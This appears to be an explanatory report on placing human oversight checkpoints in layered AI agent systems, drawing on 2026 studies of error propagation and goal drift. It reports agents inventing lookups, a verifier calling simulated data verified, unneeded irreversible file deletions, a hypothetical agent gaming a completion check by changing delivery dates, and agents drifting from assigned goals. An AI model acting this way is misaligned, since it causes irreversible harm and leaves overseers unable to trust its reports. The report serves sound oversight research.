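# Where Human Checkpoints Belong in Layered AI Planning Systems

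## The layers of a planning agent and the places for a human check

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. People give agents whole jobs, such as fixing a bug, booking a trip or settling claims. For longer jobs, the agent has to work out what the person wants, divide the work into parts, and turn each part into single steps such as a database search or a payment. A person can review the work at any of these points and stop it if something is wrong, but reviewing takes time, and agents act faster than anyone can read. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people cannot approve every action as chains of action get longer. It calls for human decisions at defined points instead, chosen by the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of what the agent is about to do.

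### One job, from goal to payment

In a hypothetical online shop, the manager tells an agent to compensate customers for late deliveries. The shop's policy refunds 10% of the order price if the parcel arrives more than two days after the promised date. The agent reads the policy and plans to find the late orders, calculate what each customer is due, pay them, and write to everyone who was owed money. This planning happens in the strategic layer, where the agent interprets the goal and chooses the overall plan.

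Next the agent divides the plan into sub-tasks, a step engineers call decomposition. One sub-agent searches the order database, another applies the rules to the orders it found, and others handle the payments and emails. Each receives its sub-task in a hand-off, with instructions and whatever context the sender included. All of this belongs to the intermediate layer, which also tracks progress through milestones and revises the plan when something does not fit. The execution layer, at the bottom, sends 200 refunds one at a time, and then 200 emails.

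An agent issues a refund through a "tool call". A language model can only produce text, so other software has to carry out the action. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how the model writes out a call with its parameters and the surrounding system, which holds the credentials, executes it. The result may then go back to the model as input for its next step. Before executing the call, the surrounding system, an ordinary piece of software, has a complete description of the action, including the customer, order and amount, and can stop to ask a person. The exact amount may not be set before this point, and a check after execution would come too late to stop the money from moving.

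Each layer can fail in its own way. Suppose the shop shows a rough delivery estimate at checkout and a firm date when the parcel ships, and the policy refers to the firm date. An agent that counts from the estimate has made a strategic error, and dozens of customers will get money for parcels that came on time. The agent could instead read the policy correctly but, when handing off to the sub-agent that applies the rules, leave out a list of customers whom the service desk has already compensated by hand, so those customers are paid twice. Or it could get everything right until the last step, then enter one refund in pence when the refund tool takes pounds, so a customer owed £8.50 receives £850. The misread date affects the whole batch and the wrong unit affects a single payment, but how errors grow in real systems needs to be measured.

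### Who fills the layers

Engineers build these systems in several ways. In what Weber calls a planner-executor architecture, a planner writes a work plan, separate workers carry out the sub-tasks and report back, and the planner revises the plan and delegates again until the result is good enough. In an orchestrator-worker architecture, a central manager agent splits the task and writes each worker's prompt. The workers may run in parallel, and another agent may merge their results. In a third design, usually called a reason-and-act loop, a single model reasons about the next step, calls a tool, looks at the result and repeats until it judges the job complete.

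These designs can be combined. Weber found that the coding agents of four major providers all run the loop, and that the loop can call sub-agents. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists a "refund agent" among the agents that can serve as tools for another agent, so a manager agent can call the refund agent the same way it calls a database.

The difference that matters to a reviewer is whether a written plan exists and how long it stays accurate. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes a predefined plan, which the system completes before work starts and follows without replanning, from a sequential one, whose remaining steps can change after every observation. A person who approves a predefined plan has at least seen an outline of everything that should follow, but a sequential plan may change soon after approval. In the bare loop, there may be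 no plan to read unless the designer makes the model write one.

The layers are therefore roles, and one model may fill all of them. In Weber's account, the prompt defines an agent, and the model behind it is in principle interchangeable. Even in the loop, the model decides at some point what "late" means, perhaps in half a sentence before its first search. Zhu and Cai (2026) warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that copies of one model with different role names do not automatically provide independent evidence, because they share training data, prompts and tools. An "auditor" agent given the same wrong reading of the promised date would approve every refund on the shop's list.

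### What makes a checkpoint

A checkpoint is a point where a person can approve, change or stop the work before it continues. As *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes it, the system pauses the action, shows a reviewer the context, records the decision, and resumes accordingly. The designer of a checkpoint has to make four choices.

In the refund job, the person could see the plan in four lines, a spreadsheet of 200 names and amounts, or one payment. The worst option is a prompt that shows little more than "allow this action?" *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) objects to such prompts because the person cannot see what authority they are granting. Clicking "allow" might release £8.50 or give the agent access to the refund account for the rest of the afternoon.

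The manager who wrote the policy would probably notice the wrong date, and a finance clerk would notice the £850, but quite often software first decides whether to consult a person at all. *Agent-Native Applications* describes a design in which an agent that is unsure sends its question to the orchestrator, which chooses whether to pass it on to a human.

Checkpoints differ in what the reviewer can change. Some accept only a yes or no, while others let the reviewer rewrite the plan, remove names from a list, or take over the browser.

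The remaining choice is whether the work waits for the person, and the usual kinds of oversight are named according to this choice. With approval beforehand ("in the loop"), the agent does nothing until someone agrees. With live monitoring ("on the loop"), the agent keeps working while a person watches and can interrupt. With later review, a person looks at what the agent has done. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) adds a common hybrid, the escalation trigger, in which the agent runs alone until it meets a risk signal, such as sensitive data or low confidence, and then stops and asks.

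A later review may come before or after an action takes effect. If 200 refunds sit in a queue until the evening, the reviewer is still looking at a proposal. Once the bank has paid them, the shop can recover the money only with great effort and loss of goodwill, so each payment is effectively irreversible. Zhu and Cai call a question that arrives after such an action notification rather than control. A check only at the start is also inadequate. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to intervene in a high-risk system and interrupt it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that a consent screen before the work begins gives nobody the means to do that once the agent is running.

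Commercial products have moved the human check towards the end of the job. In Weber's survey, products labelled "copilot" mostly had the user confirm each step, while those with the newer label "agent" did multi-step work and showed the user only the outcome.

### One system with checks at several layers

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source prototype from Microsoft Research that keeps its human checks separate from one another, which makes it useful to examine part by part. An agent called the Orchestrator writes a plan and assigns the steps to other agents. WebSurfer operates a browser, Coder writes and runs programs, and FileSurfer handles documents. The system also treats the user as a member of the team, whom the Orchestrator can consult when the other agents have failed or the task is unclear.

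| Checkpoint in Magentic-UI | What the user sees | Does work wait? | What the user may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan acceptance | A list of steps in plain language | Yes | Any step; the user can also ask for a new plan |
| Change of plan | The revised plan | Yes | The same as for the first plan |
| Action guard | One proposed action | Yes | Nothing; approve or refuse |
| Pause or takeover | Live browser and a running record of actions | Only once the user steps in | Upcoming steps, or the browser page itself |
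| Final answer | The answer, any files, the record of actions | The task is over | Nothing already done; a follow-up request can start a new plan |

The plan that the user accepts is short. In tests in the spring of 2025, Mozannar and colleagues found a median of two steps on three of their four sets of tasks, and the longest plans had nine. A two-step plan for the refund job might be "find the late orders" and "refund them", with everything else happening inside those steps.

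The action guard determines which of the agent's actions need the user's approval. Developers label each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. Actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, go to the user, and those that never are, such as scrolling, proceed without a check. Clicking a button is labeled "maybe", so a second language model judges whether to ask the user. This category is broad because "Next page" and "Pay now" are both buttons, so the human check on a payment may depend on whether the model classifies the click as a payment.

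Twelve people tried the system for an hour each. Four wanted a third option besides approve and refuse, and six thought it pointless to approve putting an item in a shopping cart. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan change they had requested themselves. The group was small and new to the tool, so these results are better evidence of what annoys people than of which errors they catch. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with the same interface missed small but consequential errors.

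Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system with a simulated user, a language model that had a human-written plan for each task and could comment on the agent's plan or help when asked. The share of tasks completed rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Some of that gain did not come from oversight, because the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, where the agent had produced none. Still, the result gives some reason to think that a little knowledge, provided at the right moment, can greatly improve an agent's performance.

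### Supervisory control and the playbook

Engineers faced this problem well before language models. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviews how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, including through "supervisory control", in which the machine does part of the work on its own. In 1983 the Committee on Human Factors of the US National Research Council held a workshop on the subject, chaired by Thomas Sheridan. Its report traces the term to the way supervisors work with staff, who turn general directions into detailed actions and send back summaries. The human supervisor of a machine repeats a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening when necessary, and learning for next time. The committee also noted that no supervisor of a complex, semi-autonomous system can be aware of everything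 going on in it at once, which is why it matters where human checks are placed.

Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman based a type of interface on the analogy with staff. In *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007), they argue that a person can delegate to a machine at various levels only if both share a hierarchical model of the tasks. Their metaphor is a sports team's playbook, where a coach calls a play by name and the players know roughly what it involves.

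Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, describes a prototype for planning the missions of uncrewed combat aircraft. The operator picks a play, say "Airfield Denial", and must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to an automated planner, or specify the play in more detail, choosing whether the aircraft fly in formation or dispersed on the way in, then setting limits on the take-off, and so on down to behaviours that the aircraft's control software can execute directly. Five selections could be enough for a workable plan for several aircraft. If the operator's conditions are impossible, for instance because the target lies beyond fuel range, the planner reports that. Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, observes that more detailed instructions take more time and effort, and that negotiating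 or reviewing plans takes still more.

In the playbook, "Airfield Denial" had a fixed place in a task model that the operator and the planner shared. The shop's manager lacks that advantage because the refund agent writes each plan afresh in ordinary words, and "find the late orders" means whatever the agent takes it to mean. Miller saw a similar problem even with plays, because short instructions always rely on unstated assumptions, such as, in the refund agent's case, that it should not pay the same customer twice.

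Suppose the manager has time for one check. If she reviews the plan, she reads four sensible lines and approves them, but she can't catch the £850 refund because that tool call doesn't exist yet. If she reviews the refunds instead, she sees a customer, an order for £85 and a payment of £8.50, which is exactly 10%, followed by 199 more refunds. The screen doesn't show that this customer's parcel arrived on time. She may also be tired by the time the £850 refund comes up. Zhu and Cai note that an operator who sees every call may miss the one that matters among hundreds. Which check should she keep, and what would she need to know about her agent and herself to choose?

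## Trace where errors start and how far they spread

To choose between her two checks, the shop's manager needs to know where her agent's errors begin and how much later work each one spoils. In 2026 several research groups examined large numbers of agent runs step by step to find this out. Their answers differ, partly because they counted different things.

### Why multiplying success rates misleads

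The simplest model treats a job as a chain of *n* steps, each of which succeeds with probability *p* regardless of what happened before it. The whole job succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). To finish half of them, it would need to get 99.3% of its steps right.

The formula is a useful warning that 99% is less safe than it sounds. But it assumes that one bad step ruins the job, that nobody repairs anything, and that an error at step 39 doesn't make one at step 40 more likely. None of these assumptions holds for the refund job. A refund entered in pence doesn't affect the other 199, and if the bank rejects a payment, the agent can enter it again. The misread delivery date makes dozens of payments wrong at once, even if the agent carries out each one correctly.

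Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, found a case where the formula greatly overestimates success. They built longer tasks from short ones that agents could do, in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. With the robot arms, GPT-5 models succeeded at 92.6% of the shortest tasks but only 40.7% at the next level. If failures were independent, it would take about twelve of the short tasks in a row to produce a drop that large, but success fell steeply after minimal increases in length. Results varied a good deal between repeated runs, though probably not by enough to explain the difference.

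### After one wrong step, another is likely

Building a better model requires knowing how errors follow each other. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,518 runs in which agents fixed software, worked in a computer terminal, or analysed biological data. Each step in their records consists of the agent's reasoning, its action and the result. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. For the software and terminal runs, the researchers also had labels marking every step as correct or incorrect.

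In software work, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use (the terminal tasks), those rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

These four numbers define a two-state Markov chain, a model in which the chance of an error depends only on whether the previous step was wrong. If *a* is the chance of an error after a correct step and *b* is the chance after a wrong one, a run of wrong steps lasts 1/(1 − *b*) steps on average. That is 1/0.596 ≈ 1.7 steps in software and 1/0.419 ≈ 2.4 in computer use. A run of correct steps lasts 1/*a* steps on average, or about 33 in software and 19 in computer use. The long-run share of wrong steps is *a*/(*a* + 1 − *b*), or 4.8% in software and 11.2% in computer use.

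The actual shares in the labels of Rahman and colleagues are 4.3% and 10.9%. The model matches them almost automatically, because its transition rates come from the same labels. A harder test is to predict the share of runs with no wrong step. Terminal runs averaged 31 steps, so the model predicts about 18% (0.947 to the 31st power), but the actual share was 55%. Some runs are much shorter than average, which raises the prediction, but hardly to 55%.

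So errors cluster in particular runs much more than the chain predicts. The terminal runs that contained any errors averaged seven or eight wrong steps. Perhaps the task was hard, or the agent held on to a bad idea for the whole run and made correct moves in between. Either way, part of the jump from 5.3% to 58.1% reflects the difference between good runs and bad ones, so the jump does not measure how often one wrong step causes the next.

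### A spell of errors can end while the fault remains

Rahman and colleagues count a step as an error if the agent commits to a decision that changes something, the decision is wrong on the evidence available at that moment, and it takes the task away from any path that could still solve it. They judge each step by what the agent does at that step. Under these definitions, the averages above can't mean that the agent usually recovers within two or three steps.

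In the shop example, the agent makes an error when it decides to count from the checkout estimate. It then calculates 10% of each order correctly, picks the right customer accounts and enters the right amounts. An annotator could mark all of these later steps correct and record an error that lasted one step, even though the money would still go to people whose parcels came on time.

Rahman and colleagues count an agent as having recovered if it finally solves the task. Agents recovered in 30.5% of the 1,122 runs with an identifiable first mistake. In software they recovered in 72% of such runs, where the *p*ⁿ formula would predict zero. In computer use they recovered in only 19%, even though a streak of wrong steps there lasts only 2.4 steps. About 84% of the failed runs in these two fields ended on a step that looked correct, so a reviewer who reads only the last few actions will usually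 see nothing wrong.

Whether agents notice their mistakes explains little of the gap between the two fields. Software agents recovered in 76% of cases whether or not their reasoning showed that they had noticed the mistake. Computer-use agents recovered in 18% of cases when it did and 16% when it did not. Rahman and colleagues attribute the gap to feedback, because in software a failing test exposes the fault and a passing test confirms the repair. If they are right, a human check adds least where such tests already exist. The refund agent has no test to detect a refund for a parcel that arrived on time.

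### Root errors and cascades

A root error is a new mistake, and a cascade error is a consequence of an earlier one. Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify 6,967 errors as root or cascade, and also by type. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of root errors but 35% of all errors. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands or repeats of an attempt that had already failed, made up 24% of root errors and 45% of all errors. The share of errors that were root errors fell from 58% in the first third of runs to 39% in the last third.

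Most action errors do stem from earlier errors, as the researchers conclude, but multiplying out their published shares still gives about 1,100 root errors in actions, compared with 770 in planning and 520 in reasoning. Agents therefore introduced many new errors while acting, even though any given action error was less likely to be a root error than one in planning or reasoning.

The 46% also doesn't measure how often the strategic layer fails, because "reasoning" here includes false assumptions about a file and misdiagnosed bugs, which an agent can produce at step 60 as easily as at step 1. In the failed software runs that the researchers chose for their benchmark, the median first mistake came at step 14, and the median run had 23 steps. In computer use, the median first mistake came at step 7, and the median run had 24 steps. A person who approves the plan before work begins reviews it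 too early to catch many of these mistakes. In 43% of all failed runs, the annotators could not name a single first mistake because the failure built up gradually.

Cascading errors account for an even larger share of failures when each later result is graded separately. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 68 data-analysis sessions with an average of 33 requests each. Later requests relied on earlier results and definitions, such as which users count as highly active. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first and last tenth of a session.

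Xu and colleagues call a failure a cascade error when the agent handles the current request correctly but relies on a wrong result from an earlier one. They group cascade errors with two other long-session failures, forgetting the relevant history and using the wrong version of the analysis. Together, the three kinds made up 52% to 69% of failures, with GPT-5.4 at the low end and Kimi K2.6 at the high end. Cascade errors were the largest of the three, so they must account for more than a sixth of all failures.

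Clearing an agent's stored work to stop errors from spreading is no substitute for identifying which earlier result was wrong. Xu and colleagues cleared GPT-5.4's stored code and variables once per session but kept the conversation. Sessions that had been going badly improved slightly, while good ones became much worse because the agent lost sound results along with faulty ones.

### Tracing a failed run back to its origin

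In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied 95 failed runs, mostly of teams of agents answering questions. They worked backwards from each failure to look for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run, then sorted these faults by what the agents were doing at the time.

| What the agents were doing | Runs in which the fault entered |
|---|---|
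| Admission: fixing the goal, limits and permissions | 13 |
| Deliberation: choosing a plan, an action or a delegation | 24 |
| Execution: issuing and carrying out an operation | 34 |
| Interpreting a result | 10 |
| Verifying | 9 |
| Recovering or escalating | 4 |
| Delivering the result | 1 |

These phases differ from the layers of a planning agent. Ten of the 13 admission faults affected what the agents passed to one another. Typically, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task, which is a bad hand-off and belongs to the intermediate layer. Of the 34 faults that entered during execution, 26 corrupted the agents' own information about the task, as when an agent reported a lookup it had never made. The other eight first appeared in a tool connection or the outside environment. A person who approved every outgoing action might have seen nothing odd in most of these runs.

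The origin came early, at a median of 18% of the way through the question-answering runs. Of the 95 runs, 88 also had a human label for the "decisive" step, the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues placed the origin before that step in 37 runs, at the same step in 40, and after it in 11. When the origin came first, the wrong assumption was usually already in the plan or a list of facts, and the decisive step acted on it. In most of the 11 later cases, the agents had repaired the labelled mistake and a different fault caused the failure.

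In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on the contradiction in seven of these runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. In one such case, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents often responded to trouble by replanning or trying again, but they typically changed only the next action, and no response fully removed the faulty belief or plan.

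The researchers also asked which safeguards could have seen each fault and acted on it:

- An independent judge who reads the evidence that the working agents ignored would have reached 74% of the runs.
- A written task contract, which fixes the goal and its limits at the start, would have reached 67%.
- Checking beliefs against the environment before acting would have reached 43%, and a rule for stopping stalled runs 40%.
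- A rule that agents must give a source for every stored fact would have reached 38%. It was also the most direct safeguard in 20 runs, more than any other, mostly because it blocks fabricated facts.
- Human review would have reached 33%, and was never the most direct safeguard.

Restoring a saved copy of the agent's state would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

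The figure for human review should not discourage the manager much, because the runs involved no people and nobody tested the safeguards. A person who reads the neglected evidence also does the job of the independent judge. The more useful lesson is that a check has to look at the right thing, since rechecking the arithmetic does not help if the team has solved the wrong task. In 44 runs, an agent verified something incorrectly, and the underlying faults included wrong decisions, invented facts and garbled hand-offs.

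Another reason for caution is that a language model, Claude, made all of these annotations, and Wang, Wen and colleagues have no second set of human labels to compare them with. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models at locating the first mistake in failed runs. The best matched the human label exactly in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Claude placed the origin of the error within one step of the decisive step labeled by humans in 59% of the runs with such a label, so the general picture is probably sound, but a difference of a few runs between phases means little.

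### How an early choice closes off the rest

Tracing a failure backwards shows which errors came first, but cannot prove that correcting them would have prevented the failure. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) could intervene in the runs they studied. Their agents answered questions by following links through a knowledge graph, a database of connected facts, where most answers were a few links away. The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

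When the agent took the most promising link each time, it left the best path after 1.6 steps on average, and then recovered to reach the right answer in only 5.4% of cases. Letting it simulate two moves ahead raised the recovery rate to 22.4%. The paper's own method, FLARE, which also uses the results of simulated paths to re-rate the first move, raised it to 29.7%. The methods compared did equally well when the researchers forced a good first move, but all failed when the forced move was a "trap", which looked attractive but led somewhere poor.

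The design partly explains that last result, since the traps included moves from which the agent could no longer reach the answer. Paths of a few links also leave little time to recover. A refund agent can reread the policy halfway through, so the 5.4% figure can't be used to estimate its chances of recovering.

Wang, Wu and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring moves one at a time can fail by any margin. Suppose an agent has two possible first moves, and the higher-scoring one leads to no reward while the other leads to an arbitrarily large one. The agent picks the higher-scoring move and gets zero. A manager who approves refunds one by one is also scoring moves one at a time, which is why she misses the misread date.

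An agent can also understand the goal but divide the work badly, which Wang, Bai and colleagues call a sub-plan error. In one of their examples, an agent moving a database deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data. The deletion may be a good step, but it comes too early. In an action error, the plan is sound but the agent gets a concrete step wrong, such as by using the wrong option in a command. The researchers report that planning errors, especially in sub-plans, and lost or neglected information come to dominate as tasks get longer, which points to the intermediate layer as a source of errors in long tasks.

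### Why the studies point to different layers

| Study | What it counted | What was most common |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Every wrong step | Faulty actions (45%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | The first mistake in a run | Reasoning or planning (46%) |
| Wang, Wen and colleagues | The earliest fault behind a failed run | Faults entering during execution (34 of 95) |
| Wang, Bai and colleagues | All kinds of error present in a failed run | Planning and memory, in longer tasks |
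| Xu and colleagues | Each wrong answer in a session | Long-session errors (52–69%), above all cascades |

The choice of what to count explains much of this. Suppose the refund agent chooses the wrong date while writing its first database search, which leads to 60 wrong payments. Someone counting only first mistakes would record one reasoning error. Someone sorting errors by phase might classify it as an execution error, because the agent was running a search at the time. Someone counting every wrong payment would record 60 failures, nearly all of them cascades.

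The definition of an error's origin also affects how early the error appears to start. Rahman and colleagues place the origin at the point where the agent commits to a wrong decision. Wang, Wen and colleagues place it at the first wrong belief that contributed to the failure, such as an entry in a list of facts, which helps explain why the origins they find come so early.

The choice of tasks also affects which errors stand out. Wang, Bai and colleagues built their longer web and operating-system tasks from short ones that GPT-5-mini had solved every time. If an agent can do all the pieces, most of its remaining errors will come from combining them, which helps explain why planning errors stood out. Rahman and colleagues did not filter their terminal tasks this way, so their agents could fail at a single command.

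Finally, the agents differ from one another and from those now in use. The software and terminal runs used 2025 models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, and quite possibly different ones. I expect early faults will still tend to spread, but the exact percentages are less likely to hold, so I wouldn't use 46% or 34 out of 95 to plan for a current agent.

### Frequent errors and costly errors

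Even with a perfect count of errors, the manager would not know where to put her check. Suppose the average refund is £8.50, the misread date affects 60 customers, and the missing list has 12 names.

| | Misread date | Missing list | Pence for pounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer of origin | Strategic | Intermediate | Execution |
| Root errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong payments | 60 | 12 | 1 |
| Money paid in error | £510 | £102 | £841.50 |

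The layers have the same number of root errors, but the strategic layer causes the most wrong payments and the execution layer costs the most money. If the strategic error had led to 200 customers being wrongly paid instead of 60, it would also have cost the most money.

An error can be serious because much later work depends on it, or because a single action does great damage that nobody can undo. Studies of task failure mostly cover the first kind. In a separate safety audit, Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions, mainly deleting or overwriting files and databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. One run counted as solved even though the agent, after running out of disk space, had cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment.

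The ordinary labels marked 54% of these actions as correct steps. A deletion isn't labeled a mistake if the task can still be finished. Of the 2,518 runs, between 3 and 14 solved the task but included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which model judged them. A log that records only failed tasks would miss all of these runs.

None of the five studies estimates what errors cost. They can suggest where to look for errors, but the manager needs her own figures for how often errors occur and what they cost before she can calculate which check prevents the larger loss.

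### How to log failures by layer of origin

The manager can collect these figures with a spreadsheet and a few hours a week. The procedure below uses backward tracing from Wang, Wen and colleagues and double labelling from Rahman and colleagues.

1. Save the whole run. Keep the goal as the user gave it, every version of the plan, the text of each hand-off, the tool calls with their results, and any human approvals. Include messages from the surrounding software. In 25 of the 58 runs of one agent team, Wang, Wen and colleagues found that a content filter had stopped the orchestrator and a script had then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Earlier labels blamed another agent, usually the web surfer, in 21 of them.

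2. Draw a random sample of all runs, including those that appear to have succeeded. Log known failures and customer complaints as well, but keep them apart, because complaints overstate the errors that customers dislike. Few people complain about an undeserved refund.

3. Start from the harm and work backwards. For each wrong result, find the earlier result, instruction or assumption on which it relied, and stop at the earliest one that was already wrong given what the agent could have known. If the shop's written policy was itself mistaken, record the origin as "before the agent".

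4. Assign the layer by asking what someone would have to redo. If entering the same refund again, correctly, removes the fault, it began in the execution layer. If the payment would still be wrong but a correct hand-off or division of the work would fix it, it began in the intermediate layer. If only a different reading of the goal or a different overall plan would help, it began in the strategic layer. Ignore the name of the agent and the time at which the fault appeared.

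5. Allow for untidy cases. Use "no single origin" when a failure built up gradually, and record a second independent fault if there was one. Wang, Wen and colleagues found a second fault in 34 of their 95 runs. If people force every failure into one layer, the totals will look more certain than they are.

6. Record how far the error spread and what it cost: the number of later actions it made wrong, the money or time lost, and whether anyone could undo the damage. Count the root error once and list its cascades under it. Note also whether the record contained evidence against the error, where that evidence first appeared, and whether the eventual fix removed the cause or only the latest symptom. The position of the evidence shows the earliest point at which a reviewer could have caught the fault.

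7. Have two people label at least part of the sample without seeing each other's answers. The annotators of Rahman and colleagues reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 on the location of the first mistake. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. If two colleagues at the shop do much worse, they should rewrite the rules for assigning layers before they count anything. A language model can suggest an origin, but given how often such models miss the first mistake, a person should confirm it.

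8. Add up root errors and losses separately for each layer, and keep the uncertainty in view. If 15 of 30 logged failures began in the strategic layer, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 67%. With 50 out of 100, the range narrows to about 40–60%. Rare disasters need far more data: 300 randomly chosen runs without an irreversible mistake are still compatible with a rate of one in a hundred.

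9. Begin a new count whenever the model, the tools or the instructions change substantially. The old log remains useful as a list of things that can go wrong, but its percentages describe an agent that the shop no longer runs.

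## Check whether the goal survives being divided into tasks

Some of the mistakes in the manager's log will be slips, like the refund in pence. In others, the agent works competently towards something she didn't ask for. Where this second kind of error first appears depends on how the goal got lost.

### Four ways to lose a goal

The agent may misread the goal at the start, as it did when it counted from the checkout estimate. The manager can see this in the strategic layer only if the plan defines "late", but her four-line plan just mentions late orders. The misreading therefore first becomes visible in the execution layer, where the first database search has to name a date column.

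A hand-off can also leave out part of the goal, either its purpose or one of its limits, as happened with the service desk's list of 12 customers. Anyone who reads the hand-off in the intermediate layer could catch the omission before money moves, but only if they know the list exists. The text reads well without it, unlike the garbled briefs that some manager agents give their teams.

Drift develops more slowly. Suppose the agent handles late deliveries every day for two months, and customers whose parcels came one day late keep complaining. The agent refunds one of them as a kindness, later finds that refund in its records, and refunds the next few. Each refund looks like a reasonable exception. The change becomes visible in the intermediate layer, when someone reviewing a milestone compares this month's refund totals with last month's. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies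 695 failures between people and agents, similarly describes goal drift as appearing in accumulated results rather than in any single exchange.

The agent may also pass a test without achieving the goal behind it. Suppose the manager agent treats the job as done when a report of late orders without a refund comes up empty. The bank rejects a few payments, and the payment sub-agent clears the report by changing the promised delivery dates on those orders so they no longer count as late. The job looks finished at the milestone, but the execution layer shows a change to delivery dates that no refund job should need. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines it as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent.

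Drift is the hardest of these to tell apart from good work, since agents are supposed to adapt. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) distinguishes the two by whether the agent's actions still serve its governing objective. An agent fixing a login bug may update a related security library, but if it starts speeding up unrelated database queries, it has drifted. This test settles easy cases, but the goodwill refunds are harder because they serve something the manager probably wants (happy customers) while breaking a rule she wrote. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews attempts to separate adaptation from drift and finds no agreed criterion.

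### Measuring drift in a trading game

Early studies avoided the problem by making the two goals incompatible. In *Technical Report*, a study of goal drift in language model agents, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a portfolio for a fictional investment firm. The standing instructions set one goal, such as keeping the portfolio companies' carbon emissions low. Every share on offer served either that goal or a competing one, such as profit, so the researchers could infer an agent's working goal from its trades. They then pressured the agents with news of successful rivals and emails from unhappy stakeholders, none of which told the agents to change their goal.

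The drift score compares each run with a baseline run without that pressure. If the baseline agent put 80% of its available money into shares that served its goal, and the agent under pressure put in 60%, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the agent under pressure put in more than the baseline agent, the score is zero. Arike and colleagues averaged the scores over 20 pairs of runs. A second score measures inaction, meaning shares that the agent should have sold but kept.

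All four models drifted. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Adding that this was the agent's only goal significantly reduced drift in every case.

Firm wording helped less when the agent had to pursue profit until the fund met a set condition and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept buying the right shares even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Agents were worse at selling the old shares than at buying the right new ones. The same problem could arise in the shop if the manager relaxed the two-day rule for a week of storms and then restored it. The agent might apply the rule to new orders but leave in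 place the refunds it had queued during the storms.

The length of the record does not seem to explain most of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, a single repeated token, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced only the agent's own earlier replies with nonsense, drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. The agents seemed to be copying the pattern of their past behaviour. Most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant, so the researchers call the evidence suggestive. All four models date from 2024, and the game was already so easy for the best of them that it would be of little use for comparing later models.

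### Taking over someone else's record

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the trading game with seven newer models or variants, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of them drifted beyond small fluctuations under the pressure over 30 steps, though GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still did.

The score measures the current portfolio instead of the whole run, so an agent that corrects its course can return to zero. The formula is 0.5 − 0.5 × (*s* − *m*)/*T*, where *s* is the money in shares that serve the goal, *m* is the money in shares that work against it, and *T* is the total budget. If the agent has invested everything, the score equals *m*/*T*, the fraction of the budget invested against the goal.

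The researchers then took a 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, gave the record to each newer model, and let it continue for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason before answering mostly identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently stuck to the right goal. In a harder version with a long temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 reached zero within 10 steps every time. Most of the others invested each new quarter's money correctly but left the old holdings alone, much as the 2024 models had done.

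How well a model followed its standing instructions over a contrary user message did not predict how well it resisted the influence of an inherited record. Qwen3-235B was among the best at the first but among the worst at the second.

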